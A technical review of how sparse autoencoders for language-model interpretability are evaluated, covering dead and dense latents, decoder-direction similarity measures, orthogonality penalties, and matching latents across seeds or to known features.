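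When decoder directions are nearly parallel, a small change in the activation can require a large change in the best code. Let $\mathbf{d}_1 = (1, 0)$ and $\mathbf{d}_2 = (0.995,\ 0.1)$, which are about 6 degrees apart. The best code for $(10, 0)$ uses only the first latent, with a value near 10, and the best code for $(9.95,\ 1)$ uses only the second. These activations are 1 unit apart, but their codes are about 14 units apart. If the directions were perpendicular, the activations would also be about 14 units apart. A one-layer encoder needs very large weights to produce such different codes from such similar activations, and training tends to keep the weights small. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that training instead pushes the outputs of such latents below zero, where they get no gradient.

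Their own SAE limits such jumps with a squared penalty on the latent values. They prove that with a penalty of strength $\lambda_2$, the best code moves at most $1/\sqrt{8\lambda_2}$ times as far as the activation does. For Llama-3.1-8B they used $\lambda_2 = 0.0001$, which gives a limit of about 35. That limit would permit the fourteenfold jump in the example, so the proof alone doesn't explain why fewer latents should die.

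Their SAE lowers the L1 penalty for consistently active latents and raises it, up to tenfold, for the others. The higher penalty could kill latents that are slow to become active, so training starts with the same penalty for every latent.

The table compares the new SAE with a TopK SAE at similar L0 values. The synthetic data have 1,024 directions that share a large common component, so they all point roughly the same way.

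| Data | L0 | Dead, TopK | Dead, new SAE | Explained variance, TopK | Explained variance, new SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 16 | 97.7% | 40.9% | 47.0% | 50.7% |
| Pythia-70M | 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 68.0% | 63.2% |
| Pythia-70M | 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 76.0% | 71.9% |
| Pythia-70M | 128 | 12.0% | 3.1% | 90.4% | 85.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 50.5% | 19.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 65.6% | 46.9% |

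On Llama-3.1-8B at an L0 of 128, the new SAE has about 80,000 live latents and the TopK SAE about 26,000, yet the TopK SAE explains far more variance. We can't tell which dictionary is better from either the live latent count or the explained variance, and Chaudhry and colleagues leave testing interpretability to future work.

The comparison also favors the new SAE, because the TopK SAEs were trained without their usual auxiliary loss. The 80% figure should therefore be compared with the 90% that Gao and colleagues found without remedies for dead latents, not the 7% they found with them. Wide SAEs can have few dead latents. Korznikov and colleagues report only 0.1% dead in their fully trained SAEs, which had up to 131,072 latents and were trained on 500 million tokens, similar to the Llama experiment.

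Chaudhry and colleagues suggest that some latents stay dead because training doesn't include enough examples of rare features. But with 400 million training tokens and an L0 of 126, the average Llama latent would have fired about 380,000 times, so a lack of examples could explain dead latents only for features far rarer than average.

An SAE can have few dead latents even when most of its live ones contribute little. On Pythia-70M at an L0 of 128, only 12% of the TopK SAE's latents were dead, but the most active tenth of its latents supplied 86% of the total activation, compared with 48% in the new SAE.

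### Random directions with hardly any dead latents

A bad dictionary can easily have few dead latents. In Korznikov and colleagues' frozen baselines, 0.5% of latents were dead when the decoder directions were random and 1% when the encoder directions were random. A low dead count therefore shows that an SAE uses its capacity, but it doesn't measure whether the latents match features. Similarly, the matching-pursuit SAEs in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments never had a dead latent but did poorly on both measures of correctness.

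A high count of dead latents isn't evidence that the remaining latents are bad. If 30% of an SAE's 100,000 latents are dead, you can delete them and judge the SAE as one with 70,000 latents. If a model had fewer features than the SAE has latents, a perfect dictionary would leave some latents unused.

### Why dense latents look like failures

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) uses the common definition of a dense latent as one that fires on more than 10% of tokens. Its figures imply that an SAE with 16,384 latents for layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B has roughly 105 dense latents. They make up 0.6% of the dictionary, but together they must add at least 10 to L0.

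Dense latents are usually hard to interpret from the text that activates them, and some SAE developers have added penalties to the training loss to get rid of them. They are suspect partly because a latent can become dense by merging unrelated features. If a latent fires whenever any of 20 independent features is present, and each is present on 1% of tokens, the latent fires on about 18% of tokens.

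Dense latents also appear when L0 is too high relative to the number of activation coordinates. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with $k = 512$ on GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 coordinates. The smallest SAE had 2,048 latents, so its latents fired on 25% of tokens on average. Probing results had improved as $k$ increased but got worse at $k = 512$, as did a measure of how few of the model's predictions each latent affects. With $k$ this close to the number of coordinates, an SAE can reconstruct activations much as PCA does, without finding sparse features.

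An automatic test of interpretability can miss this failure. Gao and colleagues used a program to describe latents by the token patterns that activate them, and its descriptions of latents in the 2,048-latent SAE at $k = 512$ scored well. They point out that latents that fire on a large share of tokens are trivial to describe this way.

### Training again without the dense directions

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents come from the training procedure or from the activations. They trained a TopK SAE on layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents' directions from all activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. As a control, they trained another SAE after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents.

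With the dense subspace gone, the new SAE learned almost no dense latents, while the control still learned many. The result was the same at widths of 16,384 and 32,768. Longer training didn't remove dense latents, since their number settled early.

The experiment shows that something in the activations causes dense latents to form, but not that each dense latent matches a feature. The dense subspace probably holds much more of the variance than the control subspace, so an SAE might produce dense latents simply because it has to reconstruct a few directions that vary a lot on every token. A control that removed the same amount of variance along other directions would test this explanation.

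### Pairs of latents that point in opposite directions

Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, which makes sense because a latent's value can't be negative. Suppose the language model stores a quantity $t$ that can be positive or negative along a direction $\mathbf{v}$. The SAE needs one latent that writes $+\mathbf{v}$ when $t$ is positive and another that writes $-\mathbf{v}$ when $t$ is negative. If $t$ is rarely near zero and is positive as often as it is negative, each latent fires on about half of all tokens.

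Sun and colleagues measure this with a score for each latent $i$:

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(\mathbf{w}_i, \mathbf{w}_j)\,\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j).$$

If two latents have an encoder cosine of −0.95 and a decoder cosine of −0.98, their score is the product of the two cosines, 0.93. Two near-duplicates with cosines of 0.95 and 0.98 would get the same score, so the signs are needed to tell the two cases apart. Sun and colleagues checked the signs and found that scores approached 1 only for opposite pairs.

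Most latents that fire more than 30% of the time scored over 0.9. The same pattern appeared in TopK SAEs for GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B and in JumpReLU SAEs at two layers of Gemma-2-2B. Studying one latent in such a pair alone shows only half of the variable, which may partly explain why dense latents are hard to interpret.

### Six kinds of dense latent

Sun and colleagues then sorted the dense latents in Gemma Scope's SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, using an automatic test for each of six types.

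| Type | What it tracks | Test | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 in size | Sentence and paragraph before layer 10, text throughout |
| Context-binding | The topic currently under discussion | Over 75% of changes from steering go the right way | Middle layers |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token | Over 20% of the encoder direction's length lies in the ten weakest directions | Last layers |
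| Alphabet | First letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most promoted or suppressed tokens share it | Last layer |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Predicts firing with a score (AUC) above 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing | Early layers |
| PC1 | The first principal component | Cosine above 0.75 | Usually one opposite pair per layer |

The 10% cut-off is arbitrary, as the alphabet latents show. Sun and colleagues found 114 alphabet latents at layer 25, and only 21 were dense. The latent for tokens that start with "r" counts as dense because it fires on 16% of tokens. The latent for tokens that start with "br" also responds to a token's first letters, but it fires on only 0.6% of tokens and so doesn't count as dense.

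The evidence is strongest for some of the nullspace latents, which seem to control how confident the model is. At the end of a forward pass, Gemma-2-2B rescales the activation to a standard size and multiplies it by a matrix to get a score for every possible next token. Some directions hardly affect any score directly, but a large value along one of them makes the rest of the activation smaller after the rescaling.

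For example, suppose the gap between two tokens' scores is four times the first coordinate of the rescaled activation, and the rescaled second coordinate doesn't affect either score. Rescaling $(3, 0)$ to length one gives a gap of 4 and the favoured token a probability of 98%. Rescaling $(3, 4)$ gives a first coordinate of 0.6 and a gap of 2.4, which lowers the probability to 92%. The second coordinate has made the model less certain without favouring either token.

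Sun and colleagues held the activation constant along each nullspace latent's direction and measured the change in the entropy of the predictions (higher entropy means less certainty). Some of these latents had a much larger effect than 50 latents picked at random. Removing the most influential pair lowered the entropy, but by much less when Sun and colleagues kept the rescaling factor at its original value, as the explanation predicts. Other nullspace latents had almost no effect, so these latents don't all serve the same function.

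The evidence for context-binding latents also comes from an intervention, but it can be interpreted in more than one way. These latents fire on long stretches of text, and their apparent meaning changes from one document to the next. For example, an opposite pair at layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

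To test the idea, Sun and colleagues had Gemma-2-2B continue a passage three times, once normally and once with the activation pushed towards each latent in a pair. A second language model compared each continuation with examples of the two latents from earlier in the same passage and judged which latent's examples it resembled. When steering changed the judgement, the change went in the intended direction 76.5% of the time for one pair and 81.5% for another. When the judge saw examples from other passages instead, the share of "unclear" verdicts rose from 2–5% to 53–80%.

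This fits the theory that the latents have no fixed meaning and mark whichever topic is current. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the latents might instead represent a general property too abstract for the judge to recognise across texts. The published percentages also come from the pairs that responded best to steering.

Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the dense latents. They suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of sparse features, and warn that a set of dense latents can span the right subspace without any one of them matching a feature. This can happen because a penalty on active latents does little to separate features that are active together on most tokens, so the SAE can represent them equally well with mixtures of their directions. The paper's title is therefore too strong as a description of dense latents in general.

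### Deciding what a dense latent is

If L0 divided by the width is close to 10%, many latents have to be dense whatever the model represents. If L0 is a large fraction of the number of coordinates, as at $k = 512$ in GPT-2 small, the SAE may be able to reconstruct activations without sparse features. Either result is a reason to retrain at a lower L0 before interpreting anything. Counts are comparable only within one layer, because Sun and colleagues found that the share of dense latents was stable through the middle of Gemma-2-2B and rose in the last two layers.

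The next step is to look for an opposite partner. If a latent has one, subtracting the partner's value from its own gives a single signed number per token, which can be tested against simple variables such as position in the sentence, part of speech and the entropy of the model's prediction. A strong correlation on fresh text is good evidence that the pair tracks something real. Sun and colleagues chose their cut-offs for illustration, and a few latents passed more than one test, but the cut-offs are reasonable starting points.

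Some dense latents may add little more than a constant. Sun and colleagues found a group whose decoder directions lie close to the SAE's decoder bias, which the decoder already adds to every reconstruction. Comparing each dense latent's decoder direction with the bias and with PC1 is quick, and can keep researchers from looking for a meaning the latent doesn't have.

You can detect a mixture of sparse features by reading examples from the whole range of a dense latent's values, not just the highest. If the strongest firings have a clear meaning and the weak ones look random, the latent may be sparse, with a threshold that is too low. You can test this by raising the threshold and checking whether the latent fires less often without much loss in reconstruction. If the examples fall into several unrelated groups, you can train a wider SAE and check whether separate latents take over the groups.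 A genuinely dense signal should stay dense at the larger width.

If a correlation looks convincing, the next step is to intervene on the dense latent's direction and measure the specific effect expected. Randomly picked latents are a poor control because most are sparse, and removing a direction along which activations hardly vary will do little. A fairer control uses random combinations of the leading principal components, chosen so that activations vary as much along them as along the dense latent's direction. If intervening on the dense latent changes entropy, or another predicted quantity, much more than intervening on these controls does, then its effect doesn't come from its variance alone.

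## Measuring similarity between directions in one dictionary

Firing frequencies describe latents one at a time, so two latents that write the same direction can both look normal. Finding them requires comparing decoder directions. The comparison uses only the SAE's weights, but the result is easy to misread because random directions are also slightly similar.

### Three measures

Suppose an SAE has $m$ latents in a space of $n$ dimensions, and every decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ has length one. The mean absolute cosine averages over all pairs of latents:

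$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j} |\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j| .$$

The mean nearest-neighbour cosine takes each latent's highest cosine with any other latent and averages over latents:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \max_{j\neq i}\; \mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j .$$

The share of near-duplicates is the fraction of latents whose cosine with their nearest neighbour is above a threshold, such as 0.7. In the three-latent dictionary from the first section, the pairwise cosines are 0, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean absolute cosine is 0.47, the mean nearest-neighbour cosine is 0.73, and two of the three latents are near-duplicates at a threshold of 0.7.

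These measures detect different faults. Replacing half of a set of 32,768 random directions in 2,304 dimensions with copies of the other half raises the nearest-neighbour cosine from 0.09 to 1, but the mean absolute cosine stays at 0.017 because only 16,384 of the 537 million pairs are copies. If every direction in the original random set is instead tilted to have a cosine of 0.2 with one shared direction, the cosine of every pair rises by about $0.2^2 = 0.04$. The mean absolute cosine then more than doubles, to 0.04, while the nearest-neighbour cosine rises only to 0.12 and no pair comes close to 0.7.

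Dead latents and the sign of the similarity affect all three numbers. Dead latents may still point in nearly random directions, and if 30% of latents are dead, 51% of pairs include at least one, so it is better to leave dead latents out. The nearest-neighbour formula ignores the opposite-direction pairs that dense latents often form, but a version with absolute values would count them as duplicates.

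### What chance gives

The cosine between two random directions in $n$ dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. The mean absolute cosine is then $\sqrt{2/\pi n}$, and a latent's nearest neighbour among $m$ has a cosine of roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n}} .$$

At the sizes below, this formula runs about a tenth too high, so the last column gives a more exact value.

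| Latents | Dimensions | Mean absolute cosine | Nearest neighbour, formula | Nearest neighbour, more exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73,728 | 2,304 | 0.017 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 65,536 | 4,096 | 0.012 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 3,200 | 100 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

No single threshold works for all three rows. In 2,304 dimensions, a cosine of 0.3 is 14 standard deviations from zero and almost certainly not due to chance, but in 100 dimensions a random latent has about four neighbours that close by chance. The simplest remedy is to compute the same measure on a random matrix of the same shape and report both values.

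That baseline assumes the decoder directions spread equally over all dimensions, but they tend to follow the activations, which vary mostly along far fewer dimensions. If the directions effectively occupy 200 of the 2,304 dimensions, chance cosines have a standard deviation of 0.07 instead of 0.02. A second baseline, with random directions drawn from the covariance of the activations (after removing PC1 if it dominates), shows how much of the similarity comes from the activations' uneven variance alone.

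### What a close pair can mean

Similarity above chance has several possible causes, and some of them are not faults.

| Cause | Effect on decoder cosines | Firing pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | A pair close to 1 | The two fire together, or divide one feature's occurrences between them |
| Splitting, as when commas and full stops get separate latents | A group of moderately close directions | Each fires on its own subtype |
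| Composition, as in "red triangle" | The composite is close to each of its parts | The composite fires when the parts occur together |
| Absorption, as in "Lily" | The specific latent is close to the general one | The general latent is silent where the specific one fires |
| Mixing caused by a low L0 | A small rise across very many pairs | No distinctive pattern |

The cosine alone can't separate these cases, so the next step for a pair above the threshold is to record the tokens on which each latent fires and read examples of both.

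### Choosing L0 from the decoder

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the small rise across many pairs to choose L0. They train SAEs that differ only in L0 and compare their values of $c_{\text{dec}}$. By the tilting calculation above, if two latents stand for perpendicular features but have picked up amounts $\gamma_i$ and $\gamma_j$ of a third, their cosine is $\gamma_i\gamma_j$ instead of zero. $c_{\text{dec}}$ needs the absolute values of the cosines because a latent can also pick up a negative amount. An L0 that is too low or too high causes this mixing, so $c_{\text{dec}}$ should be lowest at the right L0.

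The introduction to the paper's 2026 conference version describes a measure that projects activations onto the decoder, but its definition and code use the mean absolute cosine, so that is the one to implement.

In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic model with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest when the SAE's L0 was also 11, for both BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs. The minimum stayed at roughly the same L0 when they put the features in 40 dimensions, which made the true directions overlap.

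The results on language models were less tidy. The $c_{\text{dec}}$ curve for layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B had a clear minimum. At layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, the curve rose steeply at low L0 but was shallow over a wide range above that, with its minimum somewhere in that range. In both models, the bend where the steep rise began was at an L0 of around 200, where sparse probing performance also peaked. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the minimum was near 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU, and the bend again seemed to match the probing peak.

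For language models, the method that works is therefore to look for the bend, although the theory predicts a minimum. A bend is harder to locate than a minimum, and the evidence that it marks a good L0 comes from probing, which has its own biases. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say $c_{\text{dec}}$ is more reliable for ruling out an L0 that is clearly too low than for finding the best one. They recommend combining it with probing, and think the case for it is strongest in models of biology or chemistry, where labelled probing tasks may not exist.

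In practice, you would fix the width, layer and training data, train SAEs at L0 values that roughly double each time, and plot $c_{\text{dec}}$ against L0. A value slightly above the bend is safer than one below it, since setting L0 too low does more damage than setting it too high. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried to adjust L0 automatically during training. This worked well on synthetic data but took a lot of tuning on language models, partly because $c_{\text{dec}}$ changes only many steps after L0 does.

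*Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) applies a related idea to each input separately. If the active directions are perpendicular, the squares of the latent values add up to the squared length of the activation, so the paper's SAE chooses how many latents to activate by making these two quantities match. A match doesn't guarantee that the right latents are active. In the two-number example from the first section, the activation has a squared length of 25.45. The "red triangle" latent alone supplies 25.40, and the "red" and "triangle" latents together supply 25.45, so both codes match it closely. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say this kind of SAE seems to end up with a much higher L0 than most people consider practical.

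### Why compare decoders and not encoders

Each latent also has an encoder direction, and two latents can have similar decoder directions but different encoder directions, or the reverse. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that two latents should count as redundant if their decoder directions are similar, regardless of what activates them. They want each latent to work as a basic unit of explanation, and derive five requirements from this: no redundancy, coverage of all concepts, one concept per latent, no dead latents, and few active latents per input.

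They give two reasons for ignoring encoder similarity. The first is that training already removes it. If two latents have the same encoder direction and fire together with the same value, the SAE can replace them with one latent whose decoder direction is $\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{d}_j$. The reconstruction doesn't change, and one fewer latent is active. Two latents with the same decoder direction but different encoder directions fire on different inputs, so merging them wouldn't reduce the number of active latents.

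The second reason is that encoder directions are a poor guide to what a latent represents. Activations cluster around a mean direction, and Zhang and Wang argue that a latent whose encoder pointed near that mean would fire on almost every input, so sparsity pushes encoders to be nearly perpendicular to it. This is only a tendency, because a large negative bias could also keep such a latent from firing so often.

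As a check, they compared decoder cosines with the similarity of the latents' written descriptions. The rank correlation was 0.42, which supports using decoder cosine, although many pairs with high cosine have dissimilar descriptions.

A third measure compares one latent's encoder with another's decoder. If $\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j = 0$, adding latent $j$'s direction to an activation doesn't affect whether latent $i$ fires. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) penalises this product for the top-level latents of a two-level SAE and reports far fewer unused latents as a result.

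### Latents that carry most of the activation

The usual averages give every latent the same weight, but a few latents do much of the work. Zhang and Wang weight latents by dominance, the share of the total activation that a latent supplies on an input, averaged over inputs:

$$\bar\rho_i = \text{average over inputs of } \frac{|z_i|}{\sum_j |z_j|} .$$

If three latents fire with values of 6, 3 and 1, their shares of the total activation are 60%, 30% and 10%. The ten latents that fired most often supplied 7.8% of the activation in the median SAE examined, and more than 30% in some SAEs.

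Zhang and Wang tested more than 600 SAEs from seven families and sorted their latents into quarters by dominance. To measure interpretability, they gave a language model a latent's description and three passages with low, medium and high activation, and asked it to rank the passages by activation. Guessing would get the whole order right 17% of the time. The most dominant quarter scored 61.8% and the rest 64.1%.

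The difference is statistically clear but small, and it depends on the kind of SAE. The dominant quarter scored 5.9 points lower than the rest in BatchTopK SAEs and 5.1 points lower in TopK SAEs, but slightly higher in JumpReLU SAEs. The average gap persisted when Zhang and Wang compared latents with similar firing frequencies, so the dominant latents' more frequent firing doesn't fully explain it.

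Dominant latents were also more redundant. Zhang and Wang counted two latents as redundant if the cosine similarity between their decoder directions was at least 0.7, and they ignored latents that never fired in their sample. In the median SAE, a latent in the top quarter by dominance had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent.

Part of both results may come from the tiles that Delisle and Tan found around PC1. These latents count as dominant because they take large values, even though much of their output cancels out. Repeating the analysis after removing PC1 would show how much of the effect remains.

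Redundant pairs in the top quarter had an average encoder cosine of 0.43, compared with 0.66 for redundant pairs among the other latents. Zhang and Wang suggest that some of these pairs split one feature between them by context, a failure they call feature sharding. In their example, from an SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent fires on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder cosine is 0.74, but their encoder cosine is only 0.21. They fired 316 and 57 times in the sample, but only seven times together. Adding either latent's decoder direction to activations where neither fired raised the score of "aim" as the next token, by an average of 0.56 for the first latent and 0.61 for the second.

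This shows that the two latents have similar effects, as their decoder cosine already suggested, but not that they represent one feature. At a cosine of 0.74, 45% of each direction's squared length comes from the component orthogonal to the other, and that component may distinguish articles from possessives.

In 21.5% of all redundant pairs, the two latents fired at largely separate positions, which Zhang and Wang take as a sign of sharding. In another 15.3%, one latent fired mostly at positions where the other also fired, which they consider compatible with absorption. But absorption can also produce separate firings. In the earlier two-feature example, the general latent switched off whenever the specific one fired, and their decoder directions had a cosine of 0.71. That pair would count as sharding under this rule, so the 21.5% may include cases of absorption.

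### Low similarity is easy to get

A low score is weaker evidence than a high one. With more latents than dimensions, reading one latent's value linearly from the activation always picks up some cross-talk from the others. The average squared cross-talk can't fall below

$$\frac{m-n}{n(m-1)} .$$

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, show that random directions also reach this floor. With the best linear readout, seven random dictionaries had between 1.0000 and 1.0005 times the minimum cross-talk. Closeness to the floor therefore doesn't require training, although some researchers have treated it as a sign that training found an efficient arrangement.

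They also show what the ratio measures. Let $D$ be the matrix whose columns are the decoder directions, and define each latent's leverage as

$$h_i = \mathbf{d}_i^\top (DD^\top)^{-1}\mathbf{d}_i .$$

The smallest possible cross-talk for latent $i$, summed over the other latents, is $1/h_i - 1$. The leverages add up to $n$, and the dictionary reaches the floor exactly when they are all equal. In the three-latent example, the leverages are 0.82, 0.68 and 0.50, and the cross-talk is 1.13 times the floor. Three directions 120 degrees apart have leverages of 0.67 each and reach the floor. Six directions made by duplicating each of those three have leverages of 0.33 each and also reach it, so a dictionary can reach the floor even if every latent has an exact duplicate.

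Borobia and colleagues then examined 40 released matrices. They describe these as 24 SAE decoders and 16 language-model feed-forward weight matrices in their abstract, but as 40 SAEs in their introduction. Every matrix had more cross-talk than a random one of the same shape, at 1.0055 to 1.2018 times the floor. For SAEs trained on a randomly initialised copy of a language model, the ratio was between 1.0038 and 1.0065 at all ten layers compared. The excess in the released dictionaries therefore seems to come from what the language model learned, and removing it would not necessarily make a dictionary better.

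The frozen decoder with evenly spread random directions has chance-level similarity by construction, yet it did much worse than the trained SAE on both reconstruction and editing.

### Correct features can be close together

Some of the excess similarity may reflect real similarity between features. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied latents that respond to a single word and its variants. In GPT-2 small, 91% of these latents are in the first layer. Their decoder directions had a mean cosine of 0.103 with one another, compared with 0.022 among the other latents.

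These latents respond to different words and almost never fire together, so they are not duplicates. Their similarity probably comes from the model itself. Their decoder directions had a mean cosine of 0.67 with the embeddings of the words they respond to, so directions that the embeddings share would also appear in the decoder. In a wider test on seven combinations of model and SAE, deleting a single-token latent significantly lowered the model's score for its token in 178 of 208 layers.

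A mean cosine of 0.103 would result if each direction had a cosine of about 0.32 with one common direction. Under $c_{\text{dec}}$, this pattern counts as a sign of mixing, but the measure doesn't show whether the common part comes from the SAE or the language model.

Related features may also share directions because of a hierarchy. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) assumes that features on different levels are perpendicular, while features on the same level may overlap. Its matching-pursuit SAE therefore searches for directions that are perpendicular to what it has already subtracted from an input, rather than to every other direction in the dictionary.

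Cosine similarity can also make distinct latents look like duplicates when a model represents concepts on a curve. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite evidence that language models place some concepts on circles. Suppose a model placed the twelve months evenly around a circle in a plane, and an SAE learned one latent for each. Neighbouring months would be 30 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.87, so all twelve latents would count as near-duplicates at a threshold of 0.7, even though each corresponds to a different month.

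### Training against similarity

Some researchers add a similarity penalty to the training loss. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) penalises the squared dot products between decoder directions in a TopK SAE. Like an L1 penalty, this works only if the directions have a fixed length, since otherwise training can lower the penalty by rescaling them.

In *OrtSAE*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) instead penalise each latent's similarity to its nearest neighbour. At each training step, they randomly divide the latents into chunks of 8,192, find each latent's highest cosine similarity with another latent in its chunk, and add the average of the squared values to the loss. This avoids comparing all pairs at once. With 65,536 latents there are eight chunks, so a given pair lands in the same chunk about once every eight steps.

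The penalty should work against absorption. In the two-feature example, pushing the decoder directions apart moves the specific latent towards its own feature, so the general latent has to fire as well.

The table gives results for SAEs with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 70 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. OrtSAE is a BatchTopK SAE with the penalty added.

| SAE | Explained variance | Mean nearest-neighbour cosine | Composition rate | Absorption rate |
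|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 78.4% | 0.549 | 0.527 | 0.371 |
| BatchTopK | 84.3% | 0.354 | 0.490 | 0.220 |
| Matryoshka | 81.1% | 0.148 | 0.349 | 0.015 |
| OrtSAE | 83.6% | 0.112 | 0.340 | 0.095 |

The penalty brought the nearest-neighbour cosine close to the chance level of 0.09 and lowered explained variance by 0.7 points. The drop in cosine is expected because training penalises it directly, so other measures are needed to tell whether anything else improved.

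Korznikov and colleagues measured the composition rate by training a second, smaller SAE on the decoder directions and recording how much of their variance it explained. Directions with little in common are harder to compress, so any method that spreads them out will lower the rate, which means the rate is not independent evidence. A random dictionary should also have a low rate.

The same problem affects their count of new features. They compared the OrtSAE and BatchTopK dictionaries at an L0 of 70 and called a latent unique if its cosine with every latent in the other dictionary was below 0.2. 9% of OrtSAE's latents were unique, compared with 1.5% of BatchTopK's. But a random direction in 2,304 dimensions would almost always count as unique too, so the 9% could be new features or noise.

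The fall in absorption is better evidence because that test checks whether latents fail to fire on inputs where they should. The rate fell from 0.220 to 0.095 here and from 0.148 to 0.070 on Llama-3-8B. The effect was smaller when Korznikov and colleagues weakened the penalty at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B by using 64 chunks instead of four, so that each latent was compared with fewer others per step. The nearest-neighbour cosine rose from 0.10 to 0.20, and absorption rose from about 0.15 to 0.20. However, Matryoshka SAEs had a higher cosine than OrtSAE but far less absorption, so lower similarity doesn't always mean less absorption.

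Most other tests showed no clear gain. Auto-interpretability, sparse probing and editing scores were about the same with and without the penalty. The score for removing spurious correlations rose, but it comes from one of the two tests that Chanin recommends abandoning.

Korznikov and colleagues tested OrtSAE on language models, where no one can check the learned directions against the true ones. Synthetic data would allow that check, but using random directions as the true features would favour a penalty that pushes the dictionary towards chance-level similarity. A fair test would include true features that point in similar directions, and measure whether the penalty pushes the learned directions away from the true ones.

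## Matching latents to another training run or to known directions

Testing whether another training run would find the same directions as a dictionary, or whether those directions are correct, requires a second set of directions, because the angles within one dictionary show neither. Comparing the dictionary with an SAE trained from another random seed measures reproducibility, and comparing it with the known features of synthetic data measures recovery. The calculation is the same in both cases, but researchers carry out the last step in different ways, so their scores can differ a great deal.

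### From cosines to a single score

Scale every decoder direction to length one, leave out dead latents (or report that you kept them), and compute the cosine between each latent $\mathbf{d}_i$ and each target $\mathbf{t}_j$. Nearest-neighbour matching gives every latent its closest target. The average of those cosines is the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS):

$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_j\; \mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{t}_j .$$

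One-to-one matching, which SynthSAEBench uses, lets each target serve only one latent. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best assignment $\pi$, and the resulting score is called the mean correlation coefficient (MCC):

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{m}\,\max_{\pi}\, \sum_{i=1}^{m} |\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{t}_{\pi(i)}| .$$

This version averages cosines, despite its name, while other versions correlate the latents' values over a sample of inputs. Either kind of matching can also give a sharing rate, the fraction of latents whose match has a cosine of at least 0.7.

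Suppose the targets are $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and an SAE has learned three latents:

| Latent | Cosine with target 1 | Cosine with target 2 | Cosine with target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.96, 0.28, 0) | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both of the first two latents with target 1. The MMCS is 0.92 and the sharing rate is 100%, although no latent is close to target 2. One-to-one matching must pair the second latent with target 2, which lowers the average similarity to 0.85 and the sharing rate to 67%. Finding the nearest latent to each target also gives 0.85 and 67%. A nearest-neighbour score therefore depends on which set you start from. A recovery score should start from the true features so that duplicate latents can't raise it.

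One-to-one matching can maximise either the total cosine similarity or the number of pairs that meet a threshold, and these can give different match counts. If latent A has cosines of 1.0 and 0.7 with targets X and Y, and latent B has cosines of 0.7 and 0.5 with the same targets, the highest total comes from pairing A with X and B with Y. This gives one match at a threshold of 0.7. An algorithm that maximises the number of matches would instead pair A with Y and B with X, which gives two.

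Double counting seems to be rare between real dictionaries. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on GPT-2 and found that 98% of the latents matched by either method were matched by both. They preferred nearest neighbours because it takes much less computation and gives each latent its own result.

Metric names in this literature are not always reliable. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) expand MMCS as "mean min cosine similarity", but they average the maximum cosine similarities.

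The 0.7 threshold is far above chance in a language model's activation space. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* by randomly rotating one of two dictionaries, which preserves the angles within it but destroys any correspondence with the other. After the rotation, no pair of latents across the two dictionaries reached 0.7.

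### How many latents recur

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on a feed-forward network in Llama-3-8B, changing only the random seed. The SAEs shared only 30% of their latents. Paulo and Belrose saw the same problem in three language models and concluded that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

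Fewer latents count as shared under a stricter criterion. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) follow Paulo and Belrose in matching encoder and decoder directions separately. They count a latent as shared only if it has the same partner in both matchings and both cosines are at least 0.7. For one pair of SAEs, 67% of latents had the same partner in both matchings, but only 2% also met the cosine threshold.

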